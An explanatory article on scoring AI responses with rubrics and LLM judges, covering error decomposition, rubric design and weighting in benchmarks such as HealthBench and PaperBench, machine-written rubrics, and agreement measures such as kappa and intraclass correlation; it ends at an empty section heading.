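# Scoring AI Responses Against Reference Answers and Rubrics, and How Reliable the Scores Are

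## Grading as the prediction of a number

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer in free text, and anyone who builds, tests or buys one needs to know how good its answers are. A common method is grading, in which a grader reads the prompt (the question or task) and the model's response, consults a written scoring standard called a rubric, and gives a number, such as 4 out of 6. The rubric lists criteria, the separate things a response has to do, with levels or points for each. It sometimes includes a reference answer that its writers accept as correct. A grader using a holistic rubric gives one overall score, while a grader using an analytic rubric scores each criterion separately. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) borrow this distinction from education research in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*.

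A rater is the person or language model that grades a response, and a language model that does this is called a judge. Benchmark builders use judges' scores to compare models, and developers use them as rewards in training, so errors in the scores affect both the comparisons and the trained models.

### From essay raters to model judges

Examiners faced this problem long before language models. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), a study from the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service, compared the grades that many readers gave to the same student papers. More than half of the variability in grades came from random error or readers' personal preferences. Testing programmes came to rely on trained raters, commonly two per essay, with a supervisor rereading the essay when the two scores differ by more than a point.

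Page's Project Essay Grade, an early attempt to grade essays by computer, began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964, according to his *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. Lamoreaux's *Robo-Grader* reports that he tried the program on 272 school essays, each judged by at least four teachers. The program had to predict the teachers' judgments from measurable features of the text.

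The best-known test material for automated essay scoring comes from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), which the Hewlett Foundation sponsored in 2012. The full collection held 22,029 essays from six American states, in eight sets, one per prompt. Most later research uses the roughly 13,000 essays that were released with their scores. Two raters scored each essay. The tasks range from a persuasive letter about computers, scored from 1 to 6, to a paragraph about a short story, scored from 0 to 3 (Mathias and Bhattacharyya, *ASAP++*). Nine vendors entered scoring programs, and Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner reported that the programs scored about as well as people. Perelman (2024) disputes that conclusion in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, for reasons discussed below.

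The current kind of LLM judge dates from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues showed that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with one another. Expert-written rubrics for open-ended work followed in 2025 with HealthBench, a benchmark of chatbot replies to health questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites both as the basis for current practice.

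### A score as an estimate

The grader sees *x*, which consists of the prompt, the response and the rubric. It gives a number, *ŷ* ("y-hat"), as its prediction of *y*, the score the response deserves. Statisticians call predicting a quantity *y* from evidence *x* regression. The standard penalty is the squared error, (ŷ − y)², so a miss by two points is penalized four times as much as a miss by one.

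*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this set-up. Each judge receives a high-school mathematics problem, a reference solution with points for each step, and a real student's exam answer, and returns a score with reasons. The researchers then average the squared difference between the judge's score and an expert's over 224 answers.

The test counts the expert's score as correct, or "ground truth", but often there is no independent fact to check that score against. Perelman points out that quality is continuous while raters have to give whole numbers, so an essay whose true score is 3.4 may get a 3 from one competent rater and a 4 from another. Their average, 3.5, is closer to the true score than two matching 3s would be.

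If *y* is uncertain given the evidence, what number should the grader give? Let *m* be the mean of *y* given *x*, and *c* any number the grader might choose. Write c − y as (c − m) + (m − y), square it and average. The cross term averages to zero, which leaves

E((c − y)²) = (c − m)² + Var(y).

The second term, the variance of *y* given *x*, does not depend on *c*. The first term is smallest, at zero, when c = m. So the best prediction under squared error is the mean of *y* given the evidence.

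The best score for a grader to predict depends on how error is measured. Suppose that 60% of qualified raters would give a response 5 and 40% would give it 2. A grader that predicts the mean, 3.8, has an expected squared error of 2.16, compared with 3.6 for a grader that predicts 5, the most common score. But the grader that predicts 5 would match a randomly chosen rater more often, since no rater gives 3.8. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) contains a similar theorem, which shows that the ideal judge predicts the majority vote if the measure is accuracy and the average rating if it is root mean squared error.

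Exact-match checking, by contrast, compares a final answer with the reference and returns right or wrong. This works when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, but an essay or a proof has no single correct wording to match, and it can be partly right. Exact match has a similar weakness as a test of graders, because it ignores how close a prediction is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *REAL* that when the ground truth is 5, a prediction of 4 is much better than a prediction of 1, yet both count as misses. In Mao and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's score on 37.7% of the students' answers and GPT-5.2 on 33.9%, but GPT-5.2's misses were much larger, giving it a mean squared error of 5.28 against Gemini's 2.96.

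### Shift, scale and scatter

An average error doesn't show what went wrong. *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components* (Robeson and Willmott, 2023) divides the errors of any numerical prediction into three parts, and this division fits graders well. The first part is a shift, where the grader scores too low or too high by a constant amount. The second is a squeezed or stretched scale, where the scores of good and bad responses are too close together or too far apart. The third is scatter, which is error that follows neither pattern. Below are five responses scored on a ten-point scale by three invented graders, one for each fault.

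| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean squared error | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | | |
| Shift (one point low) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Compressed scale | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Scatter | 3 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 0.89 |

To separate the parts in real data, fit a straight line that predicts the grader's scores from the true ones. Let *s* be the average of ŷ − y, *b* the slope of the line, and *e* the distance of each score from the line. Then

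mean squared error = s² + (b − 1)² × Var(y) + Var(e),

where Var(y) is now the spread of true scores across the responses. Robeson and Willmott give a six-point example in which the predictions run 1 too low on average and the slope is about 0.61. The mean squared error of 5 divides into 1.00 for shift, 1.37 for scale and 2.63 for scatter. They themselves prefer a version built on absolute errors, because squaring exaggerates the share of a few large misses.

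The last column of the table shows that correlation, the most familiar agreement statistic, is perfect for both the shifted grader and the compressed one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the mean *m* of *y* given the evidence has the highest possible correlation with the truth, and that any rescaling a·m + b with *a* positive has the same correlation. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the scores are on the right scale.

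Real judges show all three faults. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its scale of 0 to 1000. The judges' average scores ranged from 189 points below the human reference to 30 points above it. Their correlations with the human scores all fell between .47 and .56, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would not have noticed these differences in average score.

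Judges can overstate the difference in quality between two responses as well as understate it. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares a judge with a human rater on 20 pairs of code samples. Each pair contains the raw output of a decompiler (a tool that reconstructs source code from a finished program) and a version tidied up by a model. Both raters favoured the tidied version in nearly every pair, but the judge reported a gap 2.8 times as large as the human's. With only one human rater, we can't tell which of them had the gap right.

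Compression is harder to establish than it looks. In Sunkavalli's data, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human mark and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this is an artefact of luck in the human scores. Some of the essays with the highest human scores were lucky, so even a faultless grader would score that group lower. To account for this, Sunkavalli sorted the essays in four ASAP sets by one trained rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scores on two sets, but there was no compression on the third and the pattern reversed on the fourth. Some compression also reduces squared error, because a grader unsure of its evidence does best by staying near the average, and one that could not read at all would do best by giving every response the same score.

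Scatter is easiest to see when a judge scores the same response repeatedly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored responses to 29 questions, repeating the scoring 50 times. Variation between repeats made up 44.7% of the total variance. A single score had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, giving a margin of error of roughly ±1.2 points, while the average gaps between competing responses were only 0.19 to 0.36 points.

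The three parts are a first approximation. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) simulates a judge using the straight line −0.5 + 0.85*y*, plus noise that grows towards the ends of a five-point scale. It adds a curved term that no straight-line correction can undo, and a bonus for only some wordy responses of middling quality. A fault like this bonus depends on something other than *y*, so the three-way split would count most of it as scatter.

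### Absolute scores and comparisons

Regression-style scoring, the approach described so far, gives each response its own number. In pairwise scoring, the grader sees two responses and picks the better one. Developers can use either kind of judgment to train a reward model, which turns a response into a single number for use in training.

Pairwise scoring avoids two of the three faults. If a grader's scores follow a + b·y, the difference between two responses is b(y₁ − y₂). The shift cancels, and the better response still gets the higher score as long as *b* is positive. Huynh and colleagues make this case for comparisons because judges' scores are often shifted or compressed relative to people's. They also note that a hundred responses need only a hundred scores, but comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons. Comparisons can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating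 A.

Comparisons don't measure how good a response is in absolute terms. A ranking of a hundred essays doesn't show whether any of them deserves to pass, since one will rank first even if all of them are bad. It also can't show whether a model has improved since last year, unless someone keeps the old responses and compares them with the new ones. And a win doesn't show how much of a task the response got right, which is what partial credit in a mathematics exam is meant to measure.

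A shift in scores does damage in these uses. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays, 56% of the whole collection passed under the human reference but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, a severe judge. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 as the judge, the average score of the same essays fell by 133 points, which on a chart over time would look like a sharp decline in students' writing.

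It is not clear whether judges handle pairwise comparison or absolute scoring better. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses, rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judges again. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. When two responses met the formatting instructions equally well, absolute scores tied at least 85% of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie in fewer than 8% of cases, although they were allowed to. Absolute scores may flip less partly because they are insensitive to differences between responses, since a grader that gives nearly everything the same score will rarely change its preference. The judges were also open models that are now old.

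*MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like model responses sound in 47 languages, supports the opposite conclusion. Judges matched human preferences more often, by up to 18 points, when they saw two responses side by side than when they scored each alone. They still gave each response its own score, so a comparison can provide context for an absolute judgment.

### Reliability and correctness

Reliability is how closely a score would repeat with another run, rater or wording of the rubric. Correctness is how close the score is to the one the response deserves. Poor reliability limits correctness because variation between repeated scores is itself error. But a reliable score can still be wrong, just as a bathroom scale can read three kilos too heavy every morning.

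Averaging repeated calls reduces only the random variation between them. If one call has a standard deviation of 0.60, the mean of nine calls has one of 0.20, but averaging doesn't reduce any shift or distortion of the scale, or a judge's consistent disagreement with people about particular responses. In Sunkavalli's study, nine of the twelve judges passed a conventional threshold for repeatability with one call per essay, and the other three needed two. Yet on three of the four ASAP sets, even the best judge's scores were further from a trained rater's than a second trained rater's were.

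Agreement between different judges is weak evidence too. On seven datasets with graded levels, Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. They then tested three language-model judges from different companies on the most confident errors of Jev, a fast classifier that chooses among fixed answers without writing text. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, while independent errors would have produced about 50%. The judges may share a bias from their training, or the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the judges' rubric. The data cannot separate these explanations.

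Agreement between human graders suggests how accurate a judge could be. When a second evaluator regraded 50 of Mao and colleagues' exam answers, the two evaluators gave the same score 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more, with a mean squared error of 0.18. The best judge matched the human score on 37.9% of the full set, with a mean squared error of 2.67. An unclear rubric is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

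Agreement with human scores amounts to correctness only if those scores measure the right thing, and Perelman questions whether they did in the ASAP study. He reports that four of the eight sets used the higher of two raters' scores as the ground truth. On the fifth set, the two raters averaged 2.31 and 2.35, while the official score averaged 2.51. Vendors could tune their programs to that higher target, whereas the study compared the human raters with each other. His more basic objection is that the study never defined good writing. The rubrics for the same four sets gave points for understanding a passage and none for the quality of the prose, so a program could predict all of those scores perfectly without assessing how well anyone wrote.

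## Building a rubric and turning it into a score

### The parts of a rubric

The writer of a rubric first decides whether to include a reference answer. Mao and colleagues included reference answers for their exam problems, and these suit tasks where most good responses reach the same result. On an open question, a rater with a single reference may mark down a good response that takes a different approach, so many rubrics contain only criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software for rubric grading that uses a reference answer only if the user adds one.

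Criteria can be general, like "is factually accurate", or specific to one prompt, like "tells the user not to double the next dose". One list of general criteria can serve every prompt, but each rater then has to work out what accuracy requires in the case at hand. Specific criteria spell this out in advance, but every prompt needs its own list. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, combines the two, with a larger share of specific criteria for complex cases than for simple ones. It uses 30 criteria per case, a number chosen after a pilot in which shorter lists missed core content and longer ones spread the assessment over minor details.

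A criterion should also be easy to apply. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) ask that each criterion test a single requirement, state clearly what counts as a pass, and make sense without the others. "Explains the risks and suggests an alternative" tests two requirements, so neither a pass nor a fail is right for a response that meets only one. When criteria overlap, a response loses points twice for one mistake. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians merged or split overlapping criteria so that no medical claim counted more than once.

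The simplest way to score a criterion is to mark it as met or not met. Raters can instead choose from several levels, each with its own value, so that a partly complete explanation can earn half the points. Levels keep more information, but raters have to agree on where one level ends and the next begins. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, uses five levels, and a conversation reaches level 4 only if it also meets everything at level 3. A routine conversation that gives the assistant little chance to show a skill gets a 4 by default. This keeps easy cases from lowering the assistant's score, but it makes a 4 ambiguous, because the assistant may have shown the skill well or the conversation may not have tested it.

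A criterion has positive points if it describes something a response should do, and negative points if it describes something a response should avoid. The size of the point value is the criterion's weight. Tkachenko and colleagues give 5 points to critical criteria, 3 to major ones and 1 to minor ones. The physicians in the clinical reasoning benchmark set weights by medical importance and the harm an error could do, regardless of the likely length of the relevant passage.

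Graders sometimes use weights that they haven't written down. Rao and Callison-Burch used a set of chemistry exam answers that came with teaching assistants' total scores and verdicts on each criterion, but no weights. They estimated the weights by regressing the total scores on the verdicts. The estimates were close to whole numbers, and on three of the four questions they explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores, so the assistants had evidently been adding up fixed points for each criterion.

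### The weighted sum

The usual way to combine the verdicts is a normalized weighted sum:

score = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0).

Here wₖ is the number of points for criterion *k*, and vₖ is 1 if the response meets the criterion, 0 if it doesn't, or a value in between if the criterion has levels. A response meets a negative criterion if it commits the fault described. The denominator includes only the positive points, so a response scores 1 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one.

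Suppose someone with a cold asks a chatbot about antibiotics. The chatbot explains that antibiotics don't work on colds and recommends rest. It adds that leftover antibiotics can be worth keeping in case the cold spreads to the chest. Two raters apply the same rubric, invented for this example, to the response.

| Criterion | Points | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that antibiotics don't work on colds | +5 | met | met |
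| Lists symptoms that call for a doctor | +3 | not met | not met |
| Suggests rest and fluids | +2 | met | met |
| Encourages the use of leftover antibiotics | −4 | met | not met |
| Score | | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The raters agree on three of the four criteria, yet one score is more than twice the other. In general, reversing a verdict changes the score by the criterion's weight divided by the total positive points. Here that is 0.4 for the penalty, but it would be only 0.2 for rest and fluids. Disagreements are common even among experts. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), physicians grading chatbot replies split on 22.5% of the verdicts examined.

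The same reasoning gives the scatter that unreliable verdicts produce. If qₖ is the chance that a rater marks criterion *k* as met, and errors on different criteria are independent, then

Var(score) = Σ wₖ² qₖ(1 − qₖ) / (Σ max(wₖ, 0))².

Each criterion adds to the variance of the score in proportion to the square of its weight, so a few heavy criteria can account for most of it. If each verdict has a 10% chance of error, the score has a standard deviation of 0.22 with the four-criterion rubric and 0.09 with a rubric of twelve equally weighted positive criteria. In practice the gain from a longer list is smaller, since a rater who misreads a response is likely to get several criteria wrong together.

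Rubric writers need to be careful with penalties because they can easily count one fault twice. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a company's evaluation of its own medical assistant, includes a rubric for a patient with uncontrolled bleeding. A response earns 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, and it loses 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency care. Two other criteria are worth 7 and 8 points. The assistant didn't tell the user to call for help and met only the 7-point criterion, so it scored −3 out of 25, or −0.12. If it had opened with that instruction, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68, so this one omission lowered the score by 0.80.

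A rubric writer could avoid penalties by rewarding the absence of a fault, but then an empty response would earn points. In the cold example, "does not encourage the use of leftover antibiotics" could be worth +4. The two raters' scores would then be 7 and 11 out of 14, a smaller gap, but an empty response would score 4. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for reviews of clinical evidence, checks for this problem by sending every criterion to the judge with an empty answer. Each criterion must come back as not met.

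If a rubric has only penalties, the formula divides by zero, so Rao and Callison-Burch's software starts the score at 1 and subtracts the share of penalty points the response incurs. The software also lets a judge say that it cannot assess a criterion, and the user chooses how to handle it. If Rater 1 had been unable to assess the doctor criterion, counting it as zero would leave the score at 3 of 10, but skipping it would give 3 of 7, or 0.43.

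A weighted sum also lets strengths make up for failures. A response that met all four criteria in the table would score 6 of 10 despite encouraging someone to take leftover antibiotics. To prevent this, PatientAgentBench lists failures that force the lowest level, whatever else the assistant did well. PhysicianBench, one of the benchmarks that *InclusionMed* (2026) reports, uses a stricter rule and gives credit only if every part passes. Both rules suit tasks where one serious error ruins the result, but they also mean that one disputed verdict can decide the whole score.

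### HealthBench

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, applies the weighted sum on a large scale. It has 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user's message that the model must answer. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), 262 physicians produced 48,562 different criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. One response earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

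Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used 3,474 of these rubrics to grade the AI-written overviews in Google's search results. The median rubric had 12 criteria and the longest had 48, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid. Physicians had written 85% of the criteria specifically for one conversation, and the rest came from a shared set of 34 "consensus" criteria on matters such as emergency referral. Following HealthBench's procedure, the researchers sent each criterion in a separate request to the judge, GPT-4.1, which marked it as met or not met.

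Each criterion also belongs to a category, such as accuracy, completeness or communication quality, so users can break a score down. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, but 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, so they lost more by leaving things out than by getting things wrong. The total score also does not show how often they made harmful or inaccurate claims. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific claim of this kind, 22.2% of the overviews made it.

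A conversation's score is the weighted sum given above, and a model's score is the mean over conversations. Every conversation counts equally, so one criterion in a rubric of two has far more influence on the final result than one in a rubric of 48. A conversation scores below zero when penalties outweigh rewards. According to the bilevel data selection paper, the official protocol keeps those negative scores in the average and limits only the final mean to the range from 0 to 1.

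Other users of the method apply the limit before averaging. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative response score to zero first, and EvidenceAgentBench does the same with its own items. If a model scores −0.4 on one conversation and 0.8 on another, the official mean is 0.2, but raising the first score to zero gives 0.4. Applying the limit early can raise a model's result but never lower it, and it helps most where the model did serious harm, so scores from the two procedures are not comparable.

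### PaperBench

Some tasks have too many parts for a flat list of criteria. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a machine-learning paper's experiments from scratch, without the original code. It covers 20 papers from a 2024 conference. Its rubrics are trees, with the whole replication at the top and the paper's main contributions below it. The rubric writers split each requirement until an expert who knew the paper could check each part in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves.

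A judge marks each leaf 1 or 0. Every higher node then takes the weighted average of its children's scores,

S(parent) = Σ w_c S(c) / Σ w_c,

where *c* runs over the children, and the process repeats up to the top. There are no penalties, so the result always lies between 0 and 1. The weights show how important a requirement is compared with its siblings, and difficulty plays no part in them.

Suppose a rubric tree has three branches: preparing the data (weight 1), writing the method (weight 3) and matching the published results (weight 1). The method branch has two leaves with weights 2 and 1, and the other branches have one leaf each. A submission passes the data leaf and the heavier method leaf but fails the other two. The method branch scores 2/3, and the total is (1 × 1 + 3 × 2/3 + 1 × 0) / 5, or 60%. A leaf's effect on the total is the product of its shares at each level of the tree.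 The failed method leaf has a third of its branch's weight, and that branch has three fifths of the total, so passing it would raise the score by 20 percentage points.

This structure lets the writer set a branch's importance independently of how many leaves it has. One PaperBench rubric has 1,963 leaves, of which 1,815 check that code ran and only 22 check that a result matched the paper. If every leaf counted equally, the checks that code ran would make up 92% of the score.

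The leaves that check results would be enough to define a successful replication, but Starace and colleagues added leaves for writing and running the code so that partial progress would earn credit. A score therefore depends heavily on which kinds of leaf count. OpenAI's o1 model scored 24.4% on the full rubrics and 43.4% on a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code. The 24.4% is a weighted share of the requirements met, so an agent could reach it without fully replicating a single paper.

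### Who writes the rubric

Rubrics like these take a lot of work to write. For each PaperBench rubric, two research engineers wrote a draft, colleagues reviewed it, and an author of the original paper corrected it over several rounds, which took many tens of hours in total. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would have been equally valid. When they tried having models write the rubrics instead, the models summarized papers very well but couldn't produce a reliable rubric from start to finish.

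*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters who writes the rubric. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses, each with a human preference for one of the two. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into a rubric of two to ten items. Judges then chose the better response in three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric the judge wrote itself, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the human preference.

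| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Guessing would give 50%. Some judges scored lower because the researchers had kept pairs that were hard to judge, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how judges would do on ordinary responses, but they can still be compared across columns. Most judges gained only a few points by writing their own rubrics, and using the human rubric added another 22 to 28.

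Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled, so more computation didn't close the gap. Two randomly chosen human criteria raised its score to 75.4%.

The machine-written rubrics often lacked the criterion that mattered. One user had asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required a response to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic under whatever rate the response assumed, so the judge preferred a response that made up a rate of 3% to one that asked for the rate. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they wrote matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too strong, since a criterion the annotators didn't think of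 may still be good.

Shared taste may also explain part of the gap, because people wrote the better-performing rubrics and human preferences determine the right answers in this test.

Some errors remained even with good criteria. One prompt asked for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback, and neither response named one. The judge noted the failure, then chose the response that met four of the five criteria. It treated an essential requirement as one item in a sum, the weakness of weighted sums described earlier. RubricBench's yes-or-no lists don't weight the criteria or mark any as essential, so the judge had to infer which mattered most.

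The results in *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) seem more favourable to machine-written criteria than those from RubricBench. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote scoring criteria for four kinds of text and then applied them. Between 60% and 100% of a model's distinct criteria corresponded to human ones for conversational replies, and between 20% and 80% did for news summaries. The results probably differ because the criteria are of different kinds. *Learning to Judge* asked for one general rubric per task, and models readily name qualities such as coherence and relevance, whereas RubricBench tests whether they can work out what a particular prompt demands.

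Different judges can score the same criterion differently. Siro and colleagues had the other models score text on criteria written by GPT-4o and by Llama. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores have almost nothing in common. For conversational replies, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.81, depending on the criterion. For summaries of biomedical papers, it was at most 0.19, and it was zero for GPT-4o's criterion on the use of terminology.

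Human-written criteria didn't solve this problem. GPT-4o used them to score the biomedical summaries, with and without examples in the prompt. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, but only 0.14 and 0.30 with the experts' scores. These models are now old, and newer ones may know the subject better.

Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI tried in October 2026 to improve machine-written rubrics by testing them on real responses. Their system drafts five rubrics for a prompt, has a judge apply them to responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and keeps the draft whose criteria best separate the two models' responses. It then writes a response meant to satisfy every criterion and adds criteria for whatever that response still lacks. Finally, it removes criteria that the weaker model passes clearly more often than the stronger one. The resulting rubrics agreed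 with expert rubrics on how to rank responses 9% more than the best competing automatic method did.

The method depends on the stronger model giving the better response. If the stronger model had confidently calculated the user's savings while the weaker one asked for the interest rate, the system could have deleted the criterion that the human annotators thought essential. The comparison with experts also used rank correlation, so it doesn't show whether the two kinds of rubric give similar scores.

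## Choosing a measure of agreement

Suppose that people and two judges have scored the same six responses on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Judge A scores every response one point too low. Judge B scores four responses correctly, one a point too high, and one a point too low. The usual measures differ on which judge is better.

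| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Kendall's τ_b | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.20 | 0.57 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distance) | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Intraclass correlation, ICC(2,1) | 0.80 | 0.92 |

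A does better on the three correlations, and B does better on the other measures. A is the better choice for someone who only needs a ranking or who knows to add a point to every score, while B is better for someone who will use the scores without adjusting them.

### Distance and correlation

Mean absolute error is the average size of a miss:

MAE = Σ|ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / n.

It is in points, so it is easy to interpret, but it ignores the direction of the misses. The average signed error, Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)/n, shows the direction, and is −1 for A and 0 for B. A one-point miss also matters more on a criterion worth 2 marks than on one worth 20, so *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) divides each error by the marks available. The same paper reports the share of scores that fall within one mark of the human's. That share is 100% for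 both A and B, but it would be 100% for any judge on a criterion worth a single mark.

Pearson's correlation is

r = Cov(y, ŷ) / (SD(y) × SD(ŷ)),

where the covariance is the average product of the two scores' distances from their own means. Subtracting the means and dividing by the standard deviations cancels any shift or change of scale, which is why A scores a perfect 1.00.

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation between ranks, with tied responses sharing their average rank. It ignores the size of the gaps between scores as well as their level. Kendall's version compares responses two at a time. If C pairs are in the same order for both raters and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

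τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T_y)(N − T_ŷ)),

where N is the number of pairs and the T terms count the pairs that each rater tied. Judge B has 12 pairs in the right order, one in the wrong order and one tie, and the humans have one tie too, so τ_b = 11/14.

### Agreement on the score itself

Cohen's kappa measures exact matches, after allowing for those that would happen by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

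Here pₒ is the observed share of matches, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater assigned the same mix of scores at random. Judge B matches on 4 of 6 responses and would match on 22% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.57. Judge A never matches, so its kappa is negative.

Kappa ignores how far off a miss is. If B had given the second response a 5 instead of a 3, its kappa would have risen slightly, from 0.57 to 0.59, because a less human mix of scores lowers the expected matches. Quadratically weighted kappa would have dropped from 0.90 to 0.58, since it penalizes each miss by its squared distance:

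κ_w = 1 − Σ w_uv O_uv / Σ w_uv E_uv, with w_uv = (u − v)².

O_uv is the share of responses that get *u* from the human and *v* from the judge, and E_uv is the share expected by luck. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, blame this cumbersome definition for how poorly people understand the measure. It becomes clearer once we notice that the upper sum is just the mean squared error. The lower sum is the squared error that random pairing would produce, so

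κ_w = 1 − MSE / (Var(y) + Var(ŷ) + s²),

where *s* is the average signed error. For A this is 1 − 1/(1.67 + 1.67 + 1), or 0.77.

Weighted kappa is the standard measure in automated essay scoring, but it combines shift, scale and scatter in one number. A's weighted kappa of 0.77 is "substantial" agreement by the bands used in *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), even though A never gives a correct score. The paper also warns that the squared penalty may not match how serious an error is under a rubric. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) adds the standardized mean difference, which is the average signed error divided by the standard deviation of the scores. It is −0.71 for A and 0 for B, so it shows the shift that weighted kappa partly hides.

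Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

With squared distances, Dₒ is the average squared difference between scores for the same response, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole pool. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores, which makes it useful when each person grades only some of the responses. But because it pools everyone's scores, it can't show whether one severe rater caused the disagreement.

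The intraclass correlation starts from a model of how a score comes about. Fang, Hutson and Yu (2025), in *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement*, write the score that rater *j* gives response *i* as

x_ij = μ + sᵢ + rⱼ + e_ij,

that is, an overall mean, the response's quality, the rater's severity or leniency, and leftover error. ICC(2,1) is the share of the total variance that comes from quality. With *n* responses and *k* raters, the estimate is

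ICC(2,1) = (MS_s − MS_e) / (MS_s + (k − 1)MS_e + (k/n)(MS_r − MS_e)),

where the mean squares MS_s, MS_r and MS_e measure variation between responses, between raters and in what remains. For humans and judge A they are 4, 3 and 0, giving 4/5. For humans and judge B they are 3.8, 0 and 0.2, giving 0.92.

ICC(2,1) lowers Judge A's score for severity but doesn't show that severity is the only problem. The consistency ICC leaves the rater term out of the denominator. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency ICC well above ICC(2,1) is a sign of systematic bias. Judge A has a consistency ICC of 1.00 and an ICC(2,1) of 0.80, while Judge B has 0.90 and 0.92.

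### Correlation and kappa with real judges

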